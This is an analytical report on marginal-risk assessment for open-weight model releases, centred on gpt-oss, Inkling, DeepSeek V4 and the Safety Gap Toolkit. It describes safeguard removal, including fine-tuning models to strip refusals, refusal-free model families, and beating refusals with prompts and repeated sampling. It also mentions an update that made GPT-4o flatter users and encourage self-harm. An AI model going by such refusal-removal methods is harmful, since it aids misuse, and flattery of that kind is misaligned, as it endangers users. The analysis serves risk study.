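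To limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the halving had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores whose biology data hadn't been cut this way. After both models were trained the same way to comply with requests, they did about equally well in biology.

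That result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, in which the filter removed nearly every relevant document. Halving the number of relevant documents still leaves many facts in the data. If each document has a 50% chance of being dropped, a fact that appears in four of them disappears completely only about 6% of the time. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment, since gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models.

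Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also say that restoring the documents that had been filtered out could have made their own attack stronger. They didn't try it, so the effect is unknown.

### Cybersecurity tests without an open rival

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and tested it on a separate set for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

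gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The trained model didn't even try to use it in 74% of cases, and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that extra practice at hacking changed so little.

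If success depended mainly on general skill as an agent, then much of gpt-oss's usefulness to a hacker probably came from OpenAI's ordinary post-training. A base model tuned on a few thousand examples might have done much worse. OpenAI had the checkpoint needed to test this, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

An attacker can also try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a variation on the usual formula for pass@k:

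pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

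The cybersecurity results support the conclusion that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High level in 2025. They don't measure marginal risk over other open models, because they compare gpt-oss only with o3. To show that gpt-oss added little to what hackers could already download, OpenAI would also have had to run R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 on the same challenges.

### Unequal training in the comparison

In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, but it trained only gpt-oss as an attacker might. For the others, the researchers used prompts and repeated sampling to get past refusals on Gryphon Free Response. As a stand-in for R1 with a browser, they tested a Perplexity research tool that appears to use R1. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities, and say they couldn't afford to train every model in the same way.

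The effect on the result is easier to see as a sum:

true lead = measured lead + (what more training would add to gpt-oss) − (what it would add to the rival)

gpt-oss had already received a lot of extra training and the rivals had received none, so the last term is probably the larger of the two. In that case, the measured lead is too big, and the true marginal risk was smaller than OpenAI reported. On SecureBio's tests, further training would have had to add only about three to five points more to R1 than to gpt-oss to erase the lead.

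The unequal treatment therefore mostly makes OpenAI's conclusion safer, though it would be a serious flaw in a study that claimed a large marginal risk. The middle term could still matter. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may have missed the full potential of gpt-oss, including small training sets and simple tools. They also say differences of a few points are hard to interpret because the tests are noisy.

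Outsiders soon showed that the rival models could be prepared in a similar way. *Jinx*, a family of models with the refusals removed, includes versions of R1-0528, several Qwen3 models and the smaller gpt-oss. *Jinx Technical Report* (2025) compares them with the originals on safety, instruction following, reasoning and mathematics. It calls the originals "base models", although they are chat models as this report uses the term. The comparison leaves out dangerous biology and hacking, so it doesn't supply the scores missing from OpenAI's study.

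OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have a seven-figure budget and experience in reinforcement learning. This is another reason to consider base models, because such an attacker could have trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was already public, instead of using gpt-oss. DeepSeek spent about $202,000 in computing time to turn that model into R1-Zero. Including this option probably wouldn't have raised the baseline much, because DeepSeek had already done the training and published the resulting model.

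The base model of gpt-oss itself wasn't public, so it didn't belong in the baseline for the release. But testing it would have helped OpenAI decide what to release, by showing how much of gpt-oss's ability in biology and hacking came from post-training. If most of it came from post-training, publishing only the base model would have given attackers less help.

The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level of risk.

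### A base-like version of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss only in post-trained form. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, released gpt-oss-20b-base, a modified version of the smaller model. It continues text as a base model does, instead of reasoning through a question and answering it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it wrote things OpenAI's version would refuse to write. In short tests, it also reproduced passages from three of six books.

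The name is misleading because Morris didn't recover OpenAI's original base weights. After critics pointed this out, Morris said the project had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". The new model is meant to assign roughly the same probabilities to text as the original, using different weights. Only OpenAI has the original, so nobody else can measure the error.

Some effects of post-training remain. The model can still do reasoning tasks in gpt-oss's original chat format, though less well, and OpenAI taught gpt-oss much of that skill after pretraining. The model also sometimes behaves like a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a conversation, but this is weak evidence because some true base models do the same.

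An evaluator therefore couldn't use Morris's model in place of the missing base checkpoint. Leftover post-training might raise its score on a biology test, and damage from the modification might lower it. The model is better suited to studying what gpt-oss has memorized, because reproducing a passage from a real book is evidence of memorization whatever else the modification changed.

### Inkling's conclusion and its missing numbers

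Thinking Machines published Inkling on July 15, 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time, and accepts text, images and sound. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as a good starting point for customization, though not the strongest available, open or closed.

According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company decided whether to release Inkling mainly by asking if it would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use.

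Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organizations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company also made helpful-only versions of both models and tested them in these fields. It concluded that they gave no new uplift and were comparable to existing open models.

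"Uplift" seems to have a narrower meaning here than in the trials with novices. Thinking Machines describes tests of models but no experiment in which people used them, so it apparently claims only that Inkling scored no higher than other open models. It describes training Inkling only to comply with requests, whereas OpenAI, simulating an attacker, also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking.

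The company didn't publish the scores behind its conclusion, but Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does include scores for refusals. StrongREJECT is a test by Souly and colleagues, and FORTRESS measures responses to both harmful and harmless requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Open-weight model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
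|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.7% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Inkling handled harmful requests on FORTRESS much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that is no evidence of which model would be more dangerous without its refusals.

For the helpful-only versions, the Inkling card gives only the conclusion. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) follows the same pattern, reporting a FORTRESS score of 71.6% on harmful requests but no CBRN or hacking scores. Neither card nor the company's account of the decision names the rival models used in those tests or gives margins of error. It is also unclear whether the rivals had their refusals removed. If not, refusals could have lowered their scores, making Inkling look more dangerous by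 comparison than it was.

OpenAI published charts of gpt-oss's biology and hacking scores, so a developer can evidently release overall results without revealing hazardous details. The programmer Simon Willison also noticed how little Thinking Machines had published, remarking in *Inkling* (2026) that the model card was much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI laboratories.

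The general scores on the card offer some indirect support for the company's conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well an agent works in a computer terminal, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. If general skill as an agent limits hacking ability, as it seemed to with gpt-oss, Inkling was unlikely to be the best open model for an attacker. Dangerous knowledge is harder to infer from general scores. On a test of short factual questions, which doesn't cover laboratory work, Inkling scored 43.9%, higher than every open rival on the card except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 57.0%.

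### When the new model is near the front

Thinking Machines was more cautious with its next model. It announced Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026 (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*), but at first offered it only through its own service, where it could monitor use and cut off access. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished.

The argument that stronger open models already exist was also weaker this time, because Thinking Machines could point to fewer of them, and those were mostly Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) calculated that Inkling 2 Small would have the highest overall score of any open-weight model from outside China. It scored 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, a demanding programming test, up from 5% for Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' own figures show a Chinese open model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,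 slightly ahead at 28.5%.

A developer with the strongest open model can't argue that attackers already have a better one. On December 3, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Moonshot, which made Kimi K3.1 Pro, could only compare it with weaker open models, and that comparison would show how much the new model adds.

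### Which releases include a base checkpoint

Developers differ in whether they release base checkpoints. DeepSeek published them for both sizes of its V4 model, Flash and Pro, alongside the post-trained versions, so outside researchers can compare a strong open model from 2026 before and after post-training.

Thinking Machines lists no base checkpoint for Inkling or Inkling-Small. The model cards list each model in two formats, BF16 and NVFP4, which differ only in how precisely they store the weights. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes the same two formats. The company calls Inkling a "base for customization", meaning a model that users can train further.

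It isn't clear whether Moonshot has published a base checkpoint for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In Thinking Machines' test of optimizing programs for specialised chips, Kimi K3 solved an average of 55.75 of 69 tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 60.5. If Moonshot did no further pretraining, that gain came entirely from post-training. A comparison between the first Kimi K3 and its base model would not have shown it.

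Neither OpenAI's study nor the Inkling model cards explain why the developer did not release the base model. One possible reason is that a base model would give competitors a convenient starting point. Another is that the developer could not point to refusal training if someone misused the base model.

Few people seem to want the base models anyway. Hugging Face's counters for DeepSeek V4 in late May 2026 showed a very large difference:

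| DeepSeek V4 version | Base downloads | Post-trained downloads | Post-trained downloads per base download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 11,900 | 1.72 million | about 145 |
| Pro | 11,400 | 2.97 million | about 260 |

The download counts don't measure how many people have the model, because a company that runs it on many servers may download it repeatedly and some people get their copies elsewhere. The counts also don't record what anyone did with the model.

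Low demand for base models doesn't lower the baseline, because a determined attacker needs only one copy. But the figures show a weakness in comparisons that assume everyone picks the best alternative. Most users choose a model that works immediately, and many malicious users probably do too. If they would never have thought of tuning a base model, a chat model could add more harm in practice than its lead over the tuned base model suggests.

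DeepSeek V4 is a good candidate for measuring that lead because anyone with enough hardware can tune its base checkpoints, which come in two sizes, and test them against the post-trained versions. Only OpenAI can make this comparison for gpt-oss, and only Thinking Machines can make it for Inkling.

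## Marginal-risk assessments and the choice of baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended their releases partly by pointing to what other open models could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had already turned this argument into a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, one kind of misuse at a time.

### Six steps for assessing a release

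1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a government have very different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm could happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Collect evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the existing risk despite those defenses.
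5. Estimate how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws). Free tools had long been available to hackers, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access than attackers to the systems they were protecting.

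"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concludes that open image models increase the risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open models made the work much easier for nonexperts, who could use a model tuned to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread wasn't feasible.

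The researchers based their low estimate for vulnerability detection on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Open models have improved so much since 2024 that an assessor would have to check all three again.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One was the Llama 2 hackathon, which they marked as lacking evidence of marginal risk. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

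The second and third steps describe a world without open models. That baseline suits a debate about whether open models in general are dangerous, but it is too low for assessing a single new release, because people already have the older open models. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines but leave the choice to the assessor.

### NTIA's three conditions

In July 2024, NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, explicitly added older open models to the comparison. Its report on powerful models with public weights counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

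- The risk is greater with public weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

A new model has to exceed every one of these alternatives, which is the same as exceeding the best of them. In the notation for harmful help used earlier, that gives

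marginal help = H(new open model) − max[H(closed models), H(search and smaller models), H(open models already public)]

A base model that people can already download therefore belongs in the baseline. The conditions don't specify how much effort an assessor should put into tuning it, although the amount of tuning effort can change the result more than the choice of model does.

NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), ties this recommendation to the marginal-risk analysis. The government would first collect and evaluate evidence. FedScoop reported that later action could include restricting access to models.

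Weak evidence was one reason for caution. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify, even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. Most research also tests models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release.

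NTIA therefore suggested watching for early signs, including what the leading closed models can do, because open models were likely to catch up within months or years. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, once a closed model gains a new hacking ability, governments and software companies have about half a year to prepare before people can download a model that has it.

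NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. That warning doesn't follow from the three conditions, under which a copy of an existing dangerous model adds no risk.

### Comparing with closed models or with open ones

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing how they would test more capable models and reduce their risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes marginal risk as central to many risk analyses. It also notes that the comparisons need shared baselines, which are hard to establish, and that assessors often don't say what kind of attacker they assume. Identifying the attacker was part of Kapoor and colleagues' first step.

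A proposal from November 2026 gives marginal risk a larger role. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. They recommend comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models. If the release only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, they consider its added risk minimal. They would then match the scrutiny to the model's position:

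| Abilities of the new open model | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Beyond the best closed models | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Equal to the best closed models | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the best closed models | Simplified testing and self-governance |

This scale is easy to apply, but it could let a risky release through. The best closed models have refusals and monitoring, and their developers can cut off a user. An open model with its refusals removed has none of these protections, so it may give a malicious user more help than a better closed model would. If open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the best model anyone can download might qualify for lighter scrutiny because closed models are ahead of it. Comparing it with other open models would avoid this mistake.

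Other parts of the proposal reduce the problem. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by modifying it, and to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Under their three-zone system, developers can release green-zone models with open weights, must release yellow-zone models gradually or with restrictions, and suspend the release of red-zone models.

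They also recommend new tests after any material change in training data, post-training, tools or agent abilities. A developer that publishes a better chat model built on last year's base model couldn't then rely on last year's assessment.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that testing modified models was still rare. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it as an attacker might and then testing it before release.

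### What the Safety Gap Toolkit measures

FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit makes some of these tests easier to run. Dombrowski and colleagues used it to test chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families before and after removing their refusals. For biology, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test also used in *Deep Ignorance*, and compliance with 283 harmful requests written by a language model. They multiplied the two to get each model's score. The safety gap is the modified model's score minus the original's.

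The figures below follow from the published accuracy and compliance for versions that the researchers fine-tuned to comply. Rounding explains differences of 0.01.

| Chat model | Original | Stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
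| Llama, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow, which is broadly right, with exceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because it complied with 18% of harmful requests before anyone modified it. In the Qwen family, much of the widening occurs because the larger unmodified models refuse more often. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen complied with 75% of the requests, compared with 20% for the 32-billion one.

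Two models in the table show why the gap isn't a measure of marginal risk. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen both score 0.53 once stripped, but their gaps are 0.53 and 0.03 respectively, because refusals had lowered Llama's score far more than Qwen's. Someone who already had the unmodified Qwen, which scores 0.50, would gain only 0.03 by switching to the stripped Llama.

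The safety gap can also understate the risk that releasing a model adds. A model that never refuses has a gap of about zero, however capable it is. If it were far more capable than anything else people could download, publishing it would add a great deal of risk.

The scores are also rough. A model that knows no biology gets about 25% on a four-option test by guessing, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with everything. Always picking the longest answer would raise that to about 0.46, judging by the result in *Deep Ignorance*. The near tie between a small Qwen model and a larger Llama may therefore reflect the test more than how useful the models are. The product also leaves out the quality of the writing. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the researchers' other method made little difference.

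An evaluator could estimate marginal risk by giving the same tests to older public models and a tuned base model. The toolkit that Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) present in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* doesn't do this by default. They designed it for chat models and note that base models may require adaptations. The accuracy test should be fairly easy to use on base models, because it only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Compliance is harder to test, since a raw base model can ramble without refusing or helping.

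### One model and four baselines

Suppose an evaluator has a good test of harmful help, scored out of 100. The stripped version of an ordinary chat model scores 60, and a stripped reasoning model built on the same base model scores 80. With invented scores for the alternatives, the gains look like this:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Gain from the ordinary chat model (60) | Gain from the reasoning model (80) |
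|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Older public model | 25 | 35 | 55 |
| Raw base model | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Tuned base model | 55 | 5 | 25 |

A critic could report that the ordinary chat model adds 40 points while its developer reports that it adds 5, and both would be correct because they use different baselines. The critic is measuring how much the model helps someone who would otherwise have only a search engine, and the developer is measuring how much its post-training adds for someone able to tune the base model.

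The right baseline for a release decision depends on what is already public. If the base model came out a year ago, the new chat version adds 5 points. If the developer publishes both on the same day, the release adds 35 points, because the older model was the best one available before. Quoting only the 5 points would then make the release look safer than it is, because the base model is part of the release.

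For a fair comparison, the evaluator should also tune the older model in the same way as the new one, which scores 60. If tuning raised the older model's score from 25 to 40, the release would add 20 points instead of 35.

With the reasoning model, the choice of baseline still matters, but even the strongest baseline leaves a gain of 25. Measurement error is less of a problem at that size. If each score has an independent margin of error of 4 points, the difference between two scores has a margin of

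√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The ordinary chat model's lead of 5 could therefore be chance, but the reasoning model's lead of 25 couldn't.

### Which checkpoints to publish

A developer with a base model and a chat model can publish both, either one or neither. Continuing the example, the table shows the best score available to each of two kinds of people. It assumes that the chat model's refusals hold against people who use it as published, and that the older model remains available.

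| What the developer publishes | People who only use models as published | People with modified models: ordinary chat version | People with modified models: reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35 | 60 | 80 |
| Chat model only | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| Base model only | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the developer publishes both the base model and the chat model, the chat model's refusals restrain only people who can't use or tune the base model and can't find a modified copy. That may still be a lot of people. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's refusals and post the result. People who couldn't have modified the model themselves can then get the higher scores too.

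Withholding the base model while releasing the chat model does little against skilled attackers. In the example, it lowers the score by 10 points, and only for people who use models as published. Withholding the base model also prevents outside researchers from measuring what post-training added.

Withholding the chat model makes a larger difference if its post-training added a lot. Publishing only the base model avoids a 5-point increase for the ordinary chat model and a 25-point increase for the reasoning model. This benefit may not last, because a well-funded group could repeat the kind of training that produced R1-Zero, and others could more cheaply train the base model on a public reasoning model's output. Ordinary users would also lose a model that works as soon as they download it.

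A developer that publishes neither can still sell access to the model through its own service. There it can monitor use and block customers, although some customers will get around the model's refusals.

Developers also have options between releasing weights openly and withholding them. Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it introduced GLM-5.3. It had security partners test the model first, then broadened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also suggest limiting downloads to approved users. This is a weaker safeguard for weights than for a hosted service because downloaded weights can be leaked, as LLaMA's were.

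These scores cover only harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The most serious objection to marginal-risk assessments is that each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. Suppose the best public model scores 25, and five developers in turn publish models that each score 4 points higher than the last. With the 5.7-point margin calculated above, none of these gains is distinguishable from zero. Every developer can report no significant marginal risk, but the best public model now scores 45.

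The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acceptable increases in risk can compound in this way, as do Wallace and colleagues in their study of gpt-oss. Under a policy like Thinking Machines', which compares each release mainly with existing open models, a rival's release of a stronger model makes the next release easier to justify.

Evaluators can solve the statistical part of the problem simply by keeping one old model as a fixed reference and testing it alongside every new release. The difference between 25 and 45 is far larger than the margin of error, so the total rise is easy to detect even though no single step was. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review cumulative trends, which would require a comparison like this.

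Detecting the rise doesn't settle who should stop. The fifth developer can truthfully say that withholding its model would prevent only 4 of the 20 points. Responsibility can be even harder to assign when two developers publish equally capable models in the same week. Each can say that its own release added nothing because the other model would have been available anyway, even though the two releases together may have added a great deal.

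A fixed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't change when a rival publishes something. In the January 2025 edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set level. They add that such estimates aren't yet typical for general-purpose AI because the risks are hard to quantify. Many AI companies instead set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

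Supporters of marginal-risk assessment reply that once a dangerous model is public, a developer that withholds an equivalent one gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. This is a good argument when the new model only matches an existing one, but it is much weaker when the new model is slightly better than all the others, since releasing it raises the baseline.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

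In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b this way, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

An underestimate of marginal risk therefore does more harm for an open model than for a closed one. If the estimated gain is 5 points with a margin of error of 5.7, a company with a closed model can release it and monitor the results, but a company about to publish weights should plan for a gain of nearly 11 points. Waiting unnecessarily is usually easier to correct than releasing too early, because the developer can still publish the weights later.

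Later discoveries can also change the estimate. A model becomes more useful for misuse if people find better ways to tune it or connect it to better tools. The same discoveries often improve older models too, so the marginal risk may not change much. But if they work only on the new model, the estimate made at release will be too low.

### Easier tools and more users

The scores above describe how much help one person can get. The risk to society also depends on how many people use it. In a simple model,

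expected successful attacks = number of people who try × each person's chance of success

Suppose 10 people would make the effort to tune a base model, and each has a 1% chance of success. A chat model with its safeguards removed raises that chance only to 1.1%, but 200 people try because it works immediately. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 2.2. An evaluator who measured only each person's chance of success would report a 10% increase.

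The fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined are a real example of this. Someone skilled with Photoshop could already make them, so the best available help may not have improved much for that person. The harm grew because people without that skill could now make them too.

One reply is that someone can post a tuned base model as easily as a stripped chat model. Jon Durbin posted Spicyboros, which was probably a tuned base model. Once such a model is available, the chat version is only slightly more convenient. This reply is strongest for popular base models, which other people have a reason to tune.

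Hardware also limits the number of users. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. More people can run a smaller model, so it could do more harm in total even if its score is lower. An assessor who looks only at the strongest model in a family may miss this.

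### What defenders gain

Open models also help people trying to prevent harm. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run them on their own machines to look for software flaws and respond to attacks, without relying on a few companies. If a release helps defenders more than attackers, the overall risk could fall even though the model gives attackers more help than anything previously available.

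It isn't clear how often that happens. Defenders have to protect everything because attackers need only one flaw. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* also points out that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target. It cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favor attackers, at least in the short term.

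Assessors also need a baseline for defenders' gains. A security company with an account at a leading AI developer can already use a closed model that Epoch AI estimates is six to seven months ahead of anything the company could download. The open release adds little for that company unless the company has to keep its data on its own machines or the closed model refuses legitimate security work. The release adds more for a hospital or small software project that can't afford the closed model. An assessor who credits the release with everything defenders could do with it, but counts only attackers' gains over older models, will make the release look safer than it is.

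The balance also differs between fields. A software company can fix a flaw that a model finds and release the patch within days, although many customers will install it late. A model that explains a virus more clearly does much less to speed up vaccine testing. Tse and colleagues list DNA order screening among society's biological defenses, and companies can screen orders whether or not anyone publishes another language model.
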